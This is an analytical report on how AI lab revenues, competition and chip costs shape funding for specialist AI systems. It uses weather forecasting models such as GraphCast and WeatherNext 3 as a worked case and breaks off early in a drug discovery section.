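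Copying reduces that share further. Anthropic said 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who were breaking its rules. Some outside experts believe much of this revenue came from distillation. Those customers paid for their requests, but they may have used the answers to build competing models cheaply.

### What slower growth or lower prices would change

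Investors are paying for growth that hasn't happened yet. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, an investment newsletter (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), calculates the ten-year return for someone who bought Anthropic at a $2 trillion valuation. If next year's revenue is about $193 billion, the buyer earns 11.4% to 13.9% a year. If it is about $82 billion, the buyer earns 2.2% to 4.5% a year, less than a US government bond would pay. Both cases assume that revenue then grows as fast as Alphabet's did in its best decade. In early December, Anthropic's shares traded 45% above their offering price, which implies a valuation of nearly $2.2 trillion. If investors came to expect the lower revenue figure, Anthropic would find it much harder to raise money.

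There was some evidence of a slowdown by then. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second. OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after reducing its target valuation and the amount it wanted. The Journal partly attributes OpenAI's flat revenue to the poor reception of GPT-6.2, but that model came out in November, so its reception can't explain flat revenue in October.

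Price cuts and contractual discounts explain little of Anthropic's slowdown. They reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, and without them growth would have been 52% instead of 47%. The price of a fixed level of performance is falling much faster, by about 47% a quarter according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. At that rate, a lab that never improved its model would have to sell nearly 1.9 times as much each quarter as in the one before to keep its revenue steady. In September, 26 days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI released a cheaper model that matched Astra on a software engineering test at about a fifth of the cost per task.

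Falling prices could weaken the incentive to build superhuman models by leaving labs with less money for research. They could also strengthen it by making human-level work less profitable, since many companies can soon sell it cheaply. A lab that wants to keep charging high prices then has to offer something its rivals can't, such as performance beyond the best human experts.

The case against a lasting slowdown is also fairly strong. Growth of 47% a quarter would still multiply Anthropic's revenue by 4.7 in a year, and Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. OpenAI's growth was uneven even before the pause, at 17% in the second quarter and nearly 50% in the third. The company says its advertising business is growing quickly and that it has new opportunities in cybersecurity. Forlini also mentions that Google's latest model was gaining market share, so some of the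 revenue OpenAI expected may have gone to another general model. Cheaper competitors could be forcing prices down, but they have not captured much revenue so far. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

The rapid growth before the pause has two possible explanations, according to You and Bye. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. Coding agents may have temporarily boosted revenue, as ChatGPT did in 2023, when OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold. It grew threefold the next year. Alternatively, each new ability may open another market, such as large projects or office work outside programming. Two flat months at one company are too little evidence to choose between them.

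Even a lasting slowdown would take time to affect research. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and it has already committed to years of computing. OpenAI reportedly had $130 billion and expected to burn $45 billion in 2026, a rate it could sustain for almost three years. If the labs cut back, they would probably protect coding and drop smaller fields first, which would give specialists in those fields more time.

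## Tracing how competition between labs moves budgets

A lab that builds general models and has billions in cash can afford almost any specialist project, but whether it funds one depends on what else it could do with the same chips and people. Competition affects that choice because a new model earns most of its money before rivals catch up, after which the lab must pay for another or risk losing customers.

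### How quickly a model's income fades

Fast growth could explain Azhar's finding that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, so the finding doesn't necessarily mean that models earn money only briefly. *Understanding Anthropic* (Hobart, 2026) gives revenue growth of 132% in the first quarter of 2026 and 144% in the second, so revenue must have risen from about $2 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion two quarters later. Even if revenue from the models on sale in late 2025 had not fallen, those models would have supplied only 18% of the second quarter's revenue, and newer models the other 82%.

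Spending on each model is better evidence. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026) lists July's spending on Claude models by businesses that use Ramp payment cards. The ten models listed account for 63% of the spending, and the three released in 2025 account for 3%, or about a twentieth of the listed total. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $65 billion in July. If Ramp's customers are typical, annualized revenue from the 2025 models fell from about $9 billion to about $3 billion in seven months. At that pace, a model's revenue halves every four to five months.

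Some developers switch much faster. Vercel, a software company, runs a gateway that passes developers' requests to hundreds of AI models. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models*, reports that models on the gateway have a half-life of six weeks. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, it reached 22% of Claude Opus 4.8's request volume in four days, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index July 2026* (2026). The gateway makes switching easy, so the half-life across the whole market is probably longer.

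Estimates of how long a lab stays ahead also differ. *The AI Colander* finds that a frontier model keeps first place for an average of 41 days, while PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that benchmark leads have a half-life of six to 12 months. Both could be right, since a model can lose first place by a single point and still be well ahead of most rivals.

### Why each lab pays for the next model

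Customers who leave an old model often move to a newer one from the same lab. The lab loses them only if it has nothing new to offer, or if a rival's model is better. Imagine two labs that share a market worth $20 billion in gross profit every six months. Developing a new model costs $4 billion. If only one lab releases a model, it takes $15 billion of the market and its rival gets $5 billion. Otherwise they split the market equally. A lab's profit after paying for any new model is then:

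| | Rival releases nothing | Rival releases a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Lab releases nothing | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| Lab releases a new model | $11 billion | $6 billion |

Each lab earns $1 billion more by releasing a model, whatever its rival does. But if both release, they earn $6 billion each, instead of the $10 billion each they would have earned if neither had. Heavy spending on general models can therefore continue even when it leaves every lab worse off. Anthropic's attitude to slowing down fits this pattern. In Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, the company will accept outside evaluators working inside it, but will carry out the rest of a proposal called "Pacing the Frontier" only if the whole industry does.

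Hobart gives a reason to doubt that one lab will end the race by driving the others out. Industries that need a lot of capital tend to support several big competitors, as cloud computing supports three companies with market shares above 10%. Rivals also copy each other quickly. Parekh notes that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's AI company all followed Claude Code with competing products.

The table probably exaggerates the penalty for falling behind. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026 partly because its models had become less useful relative to its rivals'. Customers disliked several versions of Opus, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Yet Anthropic's revenue rose by nearly half that quarter. The market was growing fast enough that a lab could fall behind its rivals and still increase its sales.

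Some customers are also slow to leave. PitchBook argues that companies have built Claude Code so deeply into their software pipelines and compliance procedures that a better rival model won't make them switch. That is plausible for large companies, but Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* finds that high-volume workloads on its gateway use more than 30 models on average, so the customers running them could move much of their spending in a day.

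A good release can also win customers back. Willison relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI's run rate rose 35% in the first part of the third quarter, to more than $40 billion, after a slow start to the year. The newspaper credited the July launch of GPT-5.6.

Competition sends some of the extra money into marketing, which doesn't make models more capable. Garfinkle (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom* that Anthropic spent more than $3 billion on marketing in the first half of 2026, nearly a fifth of its revenue.

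### How a profitable science project loses its chips

Suppose a team at a lab wants to build a specialist chemistry system. After staff and other costs, the project would earn $2 per hour of chip time. A general product would earn $3 from the same hour, and chips rent for $1.50 an hour.

| | Chemistry project | General product |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per chip-hour | $2.00 | $3.00 |
| Profit when renting chips at $1.50 | $0.50 | $1.50 |
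| Gain or loss compared with the lab's other option | $1.00 loss | $1.00 gain |

If the project needs 10 million chip-hours, it would make $5 million as an independent company. Inside the lab, it would cost the lab $10 million in lost income from the general product. The lab can therefore reject the project even if everyone agrees it would make money, and the team has a good reason to leave and raise its own funds.

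This only works if chips are scarce. A lab that could rent as many as it liked at $1.50 an hour would run both projects at a profit. But a lab that needs a lot of extra capacity at short notice may have to pay more than a small company does. At a 50% premium, each extra chip would cost $2.25 an hour. The general product would still make 75 cents an hour on each one, while the chemistry project would lose 25 cents.

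Leaving the lab doesn't protect the team from this competition, because it still has to rent chips in the same market. Rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026. An increase of that size would raise the team's rental cost from $1.50 to $1.95 an hour and cut its profit from 50 cents an hour to 5 cents. Demand from general labs can therefore push a specialist project out of a lab and then eliminate most of its profit outside.

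The same calculation applies to scarce resources other than chips, such as an engineer who could work on either project or the few managers who decide what the lab does next.

### Meta's protein team

In 2022, Meta researchers used ESMFold, a specialist system that predicts protein structures, to publish a public atlas of more than 600 million predictions. Meta cut the team of about a dozen scientists in 2023, which the Financial Times described as part of a shift towards commercial AI. Former members founded EvolutionaryScale, which in 2024 announced $142 million in funding and a new protein model, ESM3. The company used ESM3 to design a working fluorescent protein that shared only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one.

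The team lost its place in a large company, left and raised its own money, as the example predicts. But a shortage of chips is a poor explanation for why it lost its place. EvolutionaryScale trained the largest version of ESM3 with about 10²⁴ calculations. If one H100 chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second, that takes roughly 700,000 chip-hours, which would cost $1.4 million at the $1.95 an hour that Anthropic paid in 2024. Even if experiments raised the total tenfold, the chips Meta had at the end of 2025 could have done the work in about three hours.

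Meta was also cutting many jobs across the company in 2023, so salaries and managers' priorities probably mattered more than chips. A dozen scientists cost little by Meta's standards, but protein prediction brought in no advertising revenue and did not help the company catch up with ChatGPT.

The team's later history is less encouraging for specialists that rely on private investors. In November 2025, EvolutionaryScale joined Biohub, a research organisation funded by the paediatrician Priscilla Chan and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and its co-founder Alexander Rives became Biohub's head of science. The work that Meta had dropped was thus funded with money made at Meta, but as philanthropy.

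### Google DeepMind and the researchers who left

Google DeepMind is a less clear case because it seems to favour its general model, Gemini, but still builds specialist systems. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind gave projects connected to Gemini priority when its teams competed for data and computing power. Two months later, DeepMind released AlphaGenome, a specialist system that predicts the effects of changes in DNA.

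AlphaGenome may have survived because small projects need few chips. If a lab has a million chips and a science project needs 1,000 of them for a year, dropping the project frees only 0.1% of the total. With the earnings in the example, the lab would gain $8.8 million a year by moving those chips to the general product. A large lab might well give that up for the prestige, or to keep a good scientist. The pressure to drop a specialist project should be much stronger if it needs a tenth of the lab's chips.

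DeepMind's drug discovery work moved to Isomorphic Labs in 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, so the race to sell chatbots can't explain the move.

Other researchers have left general labs to found specialist companies. Liam Fedus, who had led post-training at OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who had worked on materials at Google DeepMind, started Periodic Labs in 2025. The company combines AI with automated laboratories to look for new materials, and it raised $300 million in its first funding round. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who had worked on chip design at Google, founded Ricursive Intelligence, which raised $300 million in January 2026.

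If Periodic spent a third of its money on computing, at $1.95 an hour per H100, it could use about 5,900 H100s for a year. That is about half a percent of the computing power Anthropic was using in December 2025, but it may be more than a materials team could get inside a general lab.

These departures fit the chip-hour example but don't prove it. Founders also leave because investors offer them large sums and a share in the company, and a lab might have agreed to fund the same work. A record of projects that labs had turned down would be evidence of displacement, but companies rarely publish those. EvolutionaryScale is more informative because Meta cut the team.

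Whether a specialist project that leaves a lab can still reach superhuman performance first depends partly on whether it continues at a similar pace. Periodic's funding suggests that well-known researchers can replace a lab's support with outside funding, at least for a few years. Investors may ignore a less famous team, and a general model could then reach superhuman performance first because the specialist project ended.

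### Why the race favours coding and AI research

Coding attracts labs partly because programmers create more demand for AI. Hobart reports that a business user at the 95th percentile of Claude Code spending spends about 20 times as much a month as a business user without Claude Code. Some of the programs that programmers write also send requests to an AI model whenever people use them. If a programmer builds a travel planner that runs on Claude, Anthropic earns money while the programmer writes it and each time someone uses it to plan a trip. In the chip-hour example, the general product's $3 should include those later sales.

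AI research has a similar advantage because the lab is the customer. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on research compute. An AI system that made the research 1% more efficient would save the lab $100 million a year, and the saving would grow with the research budget. To earn as much from a chemistry system, the lab would have to sell it to chemists.

Competition makes it more urgent for labs to speed up their own research, since a lab that does so can release its next model sooner. Anthropic's core plan is to do this by having AI improve AI, and there is some evidence that it already works. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research.

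METR's evidence came from inside Anthropic, which redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it might help other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

Doubling the speed of improvement would halve a specialist's lead. In the earlier example of a $50 million system that starts four times ahead, the lead would shrink from two years to one, turning a $10 million profit into a $20 million loss.

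But this follows only if progress on well-specified tasks carries over to the specialist's field. Faster AI research won't make a two-year toxicity study finish sooner, and it may help the specialist, who can use the same coding tools to analyse the results. Competition between labs most threatens specialists in fields where a computer can check the answers, which are also the fields labs have most reason to enter.

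### Cheap open-weight models

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what labs can charge. Their share of the tokens passing through Vercel's gateway rose from 11% in April 2026 to 56% in August. They accounted for only 14% of the estimated spending, according to Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, so their tokens cost about an eighth as much, on average, as those from closed models. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports that the gateway's average price per token fell by 23.2% in August.

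Many customers seem content with models below the state of the art. *Model Release Exhaustion* finds that 84% of tokens on OpenRouter, a model gateway, go to such models. The six that handle most of this traffic reach about 77% of frontier performance for 2.5% of the price of Claude Fable 5.

Open-weight models can hurt the labs even with a small market share. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that they set the price even for customers who never use them, since a buyer can threaten to switch. Meta released a closed frontier model in October and, three days later, an open-weight model with 816 billion parameters. Patience says Meta makes no money directly from either. A company with a large advertising business can keep giving models away for longer than a lab that depends on selling them.

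But customers still pay for the best models when mistakes have serious consequences. In Vercel's July index, Anthropic received 61% of all spending and at least 72% in every high-stakes use. Labs can therefore fund the next model if it is good enough for work that customers won't trust to a cheaper one.

Open-weight models lower costs for companies building specialist systems, though their success doesn't directly move money to those systems because the models are themselves general. A chemistry company can download a model that already writes code and reads scientific papers, then spend its whole budget on chemistry. Many of the resulting products would count as general if classified by where most of the development money went, but the company could build them without asking a frontier lab for chips or permission.

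### Cautious investors

Investors could slow the race by refusing to fund it. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage (Kedrosky 2026, *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*), so falling token prices reduce its income quickly. Kedrosky expects growth to slow as the coding era ends. Garfinkle argues that AI could become a commodity, which would leave labs competing mainly on price.

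Some of this caution reached the market before Anthropic's share sale. Parekh reported in late October that some investors were discussing a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion, down from $2 trillion earlier. Hobart blamed aggressive spending for a fall in AI-related shares, including Google's. Anthropic still sold its shares at the lower end of the range investors had discussed, and by early December they had risen 45%.

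Anthropic's cash would also let it keep spending for some time if investors stopped investing. According to Kedrosky, it earned $1.1 billion in interest on that cash in the first half of the year, more than its operating loss, though this income will shrink as it spends the cash.

Money that leaves general labs would not necessarily go to specialists. An investor who loses faith in AI may sell their stakes in both and buy government bonds. Specialists would gain most from investors who still expect AI to be valuable but think competition will keep general labs from making much profit. Those investors would see a drug patent or an exclusive set of experimental results as a better investment than a model that rivals match within months.

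### Public and philanthropic money for narrow tools

Governments and charities can fund specialist systems that investors won't. Suppose a project would earn only $1 per chip-hour but bring the public $5 of benefit. If chips rent for $1.50 an hour, an independent team would need a grant of 50 cents per chip-hour to break even. A general lab that could earn $3 per chip-hour from its own product would need $2 to take on the project instead. The same grant money would therefore pay for four times as much work by the independent team as by the lab.

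Philanthropic budgets are small compared with those of the labs. Biohub was planning to have 10,000 AI chips by 2028 when EvolutionaryScale joined it, less than 1% of the computing power Anthropic was using in December 2025. But 10,000 H100s could complete ESM3's training run in about three days. That many chips is plenty for a protein model, though it would not support a serious attempt at a frontier general model.

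Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a charity focused on AI risks, wants governments to change the incentives more directly. He argues in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He recommends building "Tool AI" instead, systems that lack at least one of the three and stay under human control. Narrow scientific systems such as AlphaFold fit that description.

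Aguirre proposes strict liability for the most dangerous combination, so that developers would pay for harm even if nobody could prove negligence. Less risky systems would face lighter rules. If expected legal claims cost the general product $1.20 per chip-hour, its earnings would fall from $3 to $1.80, less than the chemistry project's $2. Insurers would have to estimate that cost, which is difficult for disasters that have never happened, and a low estimate would barely affect budgets.

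Aguirre also proposes a legal limit of 10²⁷ calculations for training a model. That is about 1,000 times what EvolutionaryScale used for ESM3, so the limit would not restrict most specialist scientific models. With the same assumptions about chips and prices, a training run at the limit would cost around $1.4 billion. Labs could no longer get ahead by paying for ever larger runs, but they could still spend the money on better algorithms and data, or on making general models cheaper to use.

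A limit on every lab would also change the choice in the two-lab example, since neither lab would have to fear that the other was training a larger model. If only one country imposed a limit, its labs would be in the worst position in that table, because a rival abroad could still release a new model. Neither proposal guarantees that the money would go to specialist systems. A lab that could no longer profit from a bigger model might return cash to its shareholders instead, so a government that wanted better chemistry tools would probably still have to help pay for them.

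## Weather prediction: specialists that succeeded on small budgets

Specialist AI systems now beat the leading conventional weather forecasts on most standard measures. The computing for a single training run costs between a few thousand and a few hundred thousand dollars.

### How a learned forecaster works

A conventional forecast is a physics simulation. A weather service estimates the current state of the atmosphere from satellites, weather stations, aircraft and other sources, and a supercomputer then solves the equations for how air, heat and moisture move. Forecasts are usually compared with those of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), a public body funded by European states. Its detailed ten-day forecast, HRES, takes about an hour to compute.

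*GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes a learned forecaster from Google DeepMind that predicts the weather without solving the equations of atmospheric physics. It covers the globe with a grid of about a million points, each with 227 numbers for things like temperature, wind and humidity at different heights. GraphCast takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and predicts the state six hours ahead. It then uses that prediction as the present state and repeats. Forty steps make a ten-day forecast, which takes less than a minute on one chip.

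GraphCast learned from 39 years of weather in ERA5, a public dataset from ECMWF. ECMWF built ERA5 by feeding old observations into a modern physics model, which filled in what nobody had measured, such as the wind in 1979 at many heights and locations. GraphCast trained by predicting each state of the weather in this archive from the two before it.

Physics models improve when experts refine them or run them on bigger computers. Lam and colleagues point out that a larger archive of past weather does little to improve these models directly. Learned forecasters benefit from the archive, but they depend on physics models to create it. Most also need a physics model to estimate the current weather before they can make a forecast.

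### GraphCast and GenCast

Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES on 1,380 targets, each a combination of a variable, a height and a forecast lead time. GraphCast was more accurate on 90.3% of them. HRES did best in the stratosphere, well above most of the weather people care about. Without the two highest levels, GraphCast was significantly better on 99.7% of targets.

GraphCast is trained to reduce squared error, which favours blurred forecasts, but blurring explains little of its advantage in accuracy. Suppose the wind tomorrow will be either 0 or 40 km/h, with equal chances. A forecast of 20 has a squared error of 400 either way. A forecast of 40 is exactly right half the time and has a squared error of 1,600 the other half, for an average of 800. Training therefore favours 20, even though the wind won't blow at that speed. When Lam and colleagues blurred both systems' forecasts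 to suit the scoring, GraphCast was still more accurate on 88.0% of targets. However, a blurred forecast is a poor guide to whether a storm will hit.

GenCast, DeepMind's next major system, deals with this by producing many distinct forecasts, called an ensemble. For each step, it refines random noise into a plausible state of the atmosphere, so different noise produces a different forecast. If 10 of 50 forecasts contain a cyclone near Manila, the estimated chance of one is 20%. In *GenCast*, Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) compared the system with ECMWF's own ensemble, ENS, on 2019 weather. GenCast was significantly better on 97.4% of 1,320 targets.

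GenCast also did well on extremes. If preparing for a heatwave costs a twentieth of the harm it would prevent, preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a heatwave exceeds 5%. For someone following that rule, GenCast's day-ahead forecasts of heat above the 99.99th percentile were worth 1.9 times as much as ENS's, measured against a baseline of knowing only how often such heat occurs.

These tests used past weather, and GenCast started from ERA5's reconstruction of it rather than the estimates a forecaster would have had at the time. Tests of systems in operational use are more convincing.

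### The systems in use now

ECMWF built its own learned forecaster, AIFS, and put it into service on 25 February 2025. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that it outperforms ECMWF's physics model on the vast majority of variables and lead times. An ensemble version followed in July 2025, and a second generation of both in May 2026. AIFS now also forecasts ocean waves. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) reports that its error in wave height several days ahead is about 10% lower than the physics-based system's, which gives about an extra day's notice.

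National weather services have also adapted DeepMind's work. *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* (2024) describes training GraphCast further on Canadian data and cites a version from the US agency NOAA that starts from the agency's own estimate of current conditions.

Google released its latest system, WeatherNext 3, in September 2026. It makes a new 15-day forecast every hour, with 64 ensemble members. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026), in *WeatherNext 3*, find that its forecasts of the upper atmosphere have about 5% less error than those of WeatherNext 2, from the year before. This is equivalent to forecasting about six hours further ahead with the same accuracy. Forecasting has traditionally gained a day per decade, or 2.4 hours a year, so this is roughly twice the usual pace.

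In a six-week live comparison in summer 2026, WeatherNext 3 had about 10% less error than the AIFS ensemble over the first week of each forecast. The test was short, and Google ran it. Brightband's *Operational WeatherBench*, an independent leaderboard, scores AI and physics-based forecasts every day, which should make it hard for any developer to exaggerate its model's accuracy for long.

WeatherNext 3's measured improvement in rain forecasts depends heavily on the data used to score them. At short range, Rasp and colleagues found that its error was up to 60% lower than that of WeatherNext 2 and ENS when scored against a satellite-based dataset, up to 30% lower against American ground radar, and up to 10% lower against rain gauges. WeatherNext 3 had trained on earlier years of the satellite dataset, so the radar and gauge figures are a fairer guide.

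Physics-based forecasts have also improved. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that a November 2024 upgrade improved ENS's upper-air scores more than any other single upgrade since 2011. GenCast's 97.4% win rate was against the 2019 version of ENS, before this upgrade.

### Where learned forecasts are weak

Heavy rain is the most important gap in the evidence for WeatherNext 3. Rasp and colleagues test its rain forecasts only up to 4 millimetres in six hours, a moderate amount, because heavier rain is too rare for reliable scores. They leave extremes for future work. A system could therefore lead on nearly every published measure without having been tested on the floods that do the most damage.

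Individual forecasts in the ensemble also contain errors no physics model would make. Some show faint hexagons in the rain, left by the mesh the network computes on. Temperatures can jump every six hours, when one step ends and the next begins. These errors largely disappear from statistics such as the ensemble median. WeatherNext 3's forecasts of the strength and size of tropical cyclones also tend to be more overconfident than its predecessor's.

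Anyone who runs a learned forecaster also has to keep up with changes to the physics model that supplies its starting data, and somebody else may control that model. When ECMWF upgraded its physics model in May 2026, the starting data for AIFS changed too. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* shows that the retrained AIFS scored worse in the Arctic with the new data than the old AIFS had with the old data. The retrained version still did better than the old one when both started from the new data.

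ECMWF is trying to remove this dependence. In November 2026 it announced real-time forecasts from a system that works directly from observations (*From observations to forecasts*, 2026). Rasp and colleagues call such work promising, but note that most global systems of this kind are not in regular service or are less detailed than physics-based ones. For now, ECMWF (2026) says it wants to combine physics-based modelling with AI, not replace it.

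### What training costs

Training GenCast took about five days on 32 TPUs, Google's AI chips. Price and colleagues call the chips "TPUv5" but don't say which of two versions they used. Google Cloud has listed one version at $1.20 an hour and the other at $4.20.

32 chips × 5 days × 24 hours = 3,840 chip-hours

3,840 × $1.20 = about $4,600

3,840 × $4.20 = about $16,000

WeatherNext 3 needed far more compute. Its two networks took 4.8 chip-years on an older TPU and 8.9 on the newest, the TPU7x. The TPU7x has no list price, but Spheron, a cloud computing vendor, repeats an estimate that Anthropic pays about $1.60 an hour for it. The table uses that figure for the TPU7x and $4.20 an hour for the older chips.

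| System | Chip-hours for training | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 21,500 | $90,000 |
| GenCast | 3,840 | $4,600 to $16,000 |
| WeatherNext 3 | 120,000 | $300,000 |

A smaller customer would pay more than Anthropic for the newest chips. But even at $10 an hour per chip, WeatherNext 3's training would have cost less than $1 million.

The whole project cost more than that. If the final training run accounted for a tenth of the spending on research compute, roughly the share at OpenAI in 2024, compute cost $3 million in total. The paper has 25 authors. If each worked on it for a year at a cost of $500,000, that adds $12.5 million, for a total of $15.5 million. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent that much on research compute every 11 or 12 hours on average.

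Running WeatherNext 3 may cost more than training it. One ensemble member takes 6.3 minutes on four chips, so 64 members take about 27 chip-hours, or $113 at $4.20 per chip-hour. Running all 64 members every hour would cost about $1 million a year. Other systems are much cheaper to run. *WeatherMesh-3* describes one that produces a 14-day global forecast in 12 seconds on a single consumer graphics card.

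### Why so little money was enough

The main reason is that the most expensive ingredient, the ERA5 dataset, is free for anyone to download from a European Union climate service. Taxpayers had already paid for the satellites and weather stations, and for decades of work on the physics model that turned their measurements into a complete record. Rasp and colleagues credit ERA5 as a major contributor to the rapid progress of AI forecasting. The $15.5 million doesn't include this public spending, which is a hidden subsidy to everyone who builds a learned forecaster.

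The subsidy continues after training because WeatherNext 3 starts each forecast from ECMWF's estimate of the atmosphere. A company that had to run its own satellites and physics model would need a much larger budget.

Free data like ERA5 makes a large budget less of an advantage, and it probably keeps the stand-alone cost below the adaptation cost. It doesn't favour specialists directly, because general labs can download it too.

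Forecasters also agree fairly well on what counts as a good forecast, so a developer can compare two versions of a system on thousands of past days and keep the better one without asking an expert to judge. The archive is also large, since 39 years of weather at six-hour intervals comes to about 57,000 states of the atmosphere, each with 236 million numbers. Neighbouring points have similar weather, so some of this data is redundant, but it was evidently enough for GraphCast. Its network has only 36.7 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as BloombergGPT.

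New feedback also arrives quickly, since a developer can check a one-day forecast the next day. ECMWF runs a contest for forecasts several weeks ahead, which attracted 42 teams in its first competitive year and scores their forecasts every week. Feedback on rare events comes less often. A flood that happens once a century at a given place has probably not happened there in 39 years of data, so a system has to learn about it from similar floods elsewhere.

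### Who pays

Public agencies fund weather forecasting because it protects people, whether or not anyone buys the forecasts. Machine-learning models also save these agencies money. *Beyond Resolution* (2025) puts AIFS's energy efficiency at about 1,000 times that of conventional systems. That figure excludes the energy used to estimate the current weather, an estimate AIFS still needs.

Energy companies have a more direct reason to want better forecasts. Price and colleagues tested GenCast's wind forecasts at more than 5,000 wind farm locations and found about 20% less error than ENS up to two days ahead. Suppose a company sells its wind power a day in advance and pays $10 for every megawatt-hour by which its output differs from what it sold. If those differences total 500,000 megawatt-hours a year, it pays $5 million. Reducing them by 20% would save $1 million a year, about the estimated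 cost of running WeatherNext 3 every hour. Google's *Benefits and limitations* lists wind speed at 100 metres and sunlight at the ground among WeatherNext 3's outputs for energy companies.

A power trader, by contrast, may pay a lot for a private forecast that is only slightly better than the public one, because prices already reflect the public forecast. Insurers could use early warnings to help customers protect their property. Typhoon Hagibis caused more than $17 billion of damage in Japan in 2019. A forecast that prevented 0.1% of that damage would have saved $17 million, more than the estimated cost of developing WeatherNext 3.

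Most of that saving would go to people who never paid for the forecast, which may be why the leading private systems come from companies that earn their money elsewhere. WeatherNext 3 now supplies Google's Search, Maps, cloud service and Gemini, according to the company's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026). Google can justify the cost if the forecasts make those products a little more useful. Google DeepMind is also releasing its cyclone model openly, and says the model's forecasts can give an extra day of warning (*AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones*, 2026). Scientific prestige is probably part of the motive. A team led by Microsoft won a recent round of ECMWF's contest, and these systems cost little enough that a large company can compete just for the prestige.

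### Whether this counts as superhuman

In one sense, weather forecasting became superhuman decades ago, when computers took it over, because no meteorologist could calculate 236 million numbers by hand. A model that beats HRES or ENS has outperformed earlier software, not human experts using their usual tools.

A hurricane forecaster compares several models, knows where each tends to go wrong, and adjusts the forecast accordingly. A fair test would compare WeatherNext 3 alone with a forecaster who has ENS and the other models available. The scorecards for GraphCast, GenCast and WeatherNext 3 compare models only with other models, so they don't show whether WeatherNext 3 does better than such a forecaster.

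A learned forecaster probably does better than experts who have only the tools of 2020, at least for routine forecasts of temperature and wind a few days ahead. Experts in 2026 can consult AIFS and WeatherNext, and may still improve on their forecasts, especially when the weather is unusual. It is therefore reasonable to call learned forecasters superhuman at routine global forecasts when compared with experts using the older tools, but this has not yet been established for heavy rain or against experts who use the new systems.

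### Whether a general model could do it alone

None of the published comparisons includes a general model working without a specialist forecasting system, so there is no direct evidence that one can compete. Cost is one likely reason. At one token per number, a ten-day forecast as detailed as GraphCast's would take 9.4 billion tokens, or about $9,400 at $1 per million tokens. GraphCast produces its forecast in under a minute on one of Google's chips, and a minute costs about 7 cents. A general model could predict fewer numbers, but its forecast would be much cruder.

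Google has one of the strongest general models, Gemini, and a leading weather system, WeatherNext. It supplies Gemini with WeatherNext's forecasts rather than relying on Gemini to predict the weather. Gemini might still become superhuman at a larger task that uses those forecasts, such as deciding when to evacuate a town.

A general model could also try hundreds of designs for a specialist weather system, since a training run can cost less than $20,000 and each design can be scored automatically.

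## Drug discovery: specialists with large budgets and slow feedback

A company that designs a drug may wait ten years to learn whether it works, while a weather forecaster finds out within days whether a forecast was right. Most drugs that reach human trials fail. Investors still put a reported $23.2 billion into AI drug discovery in 2026, because one successful medicine can earn billions of dollars a year.

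### From a target to an approved drug

Most drugs work by attaching to a target, usually a protein involved in a disease, and changing what it does. The timings below are rough, and projects vary widely.

| Stage | What happens | Time | Where AI helps now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Researchers look for a protein that affects the disease | 1 year | Searching papers and genetic data |
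| Designing a molecule | Chemists find something that binds to the target, then improve it | 3 years | Predicting structures and binding, proposing molecules |
| Preclinical tests | Researchers check for harm in cells and animals | 1 year | Predicting some toxic effects |
| Phase 1 trial | A few dozen people take the drug to test its safety | 1.5 years | Planning and paperwork |
| Phase 2 trial | Up to a few hundred patients take it to see whether it works, and at what dose | 2 years | Planning and paperwork |
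| Phase 3 trial | Hundreds or thousands of patients take it or a comparison treatment | 2.5 years | Planning and paperwork |
| Review | Regulators examine the evidence | 1 year | Drafting documents |

AI has helped most with designing molecules. Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) reports a survey of 80 biopharma leaders and insiders that found AI was cutting the time and cost of preclinical work by as much as 70%. A 70% cut to all of the first five years in the table would save 3.5 years and shorten the total from 12 years to 8.5.

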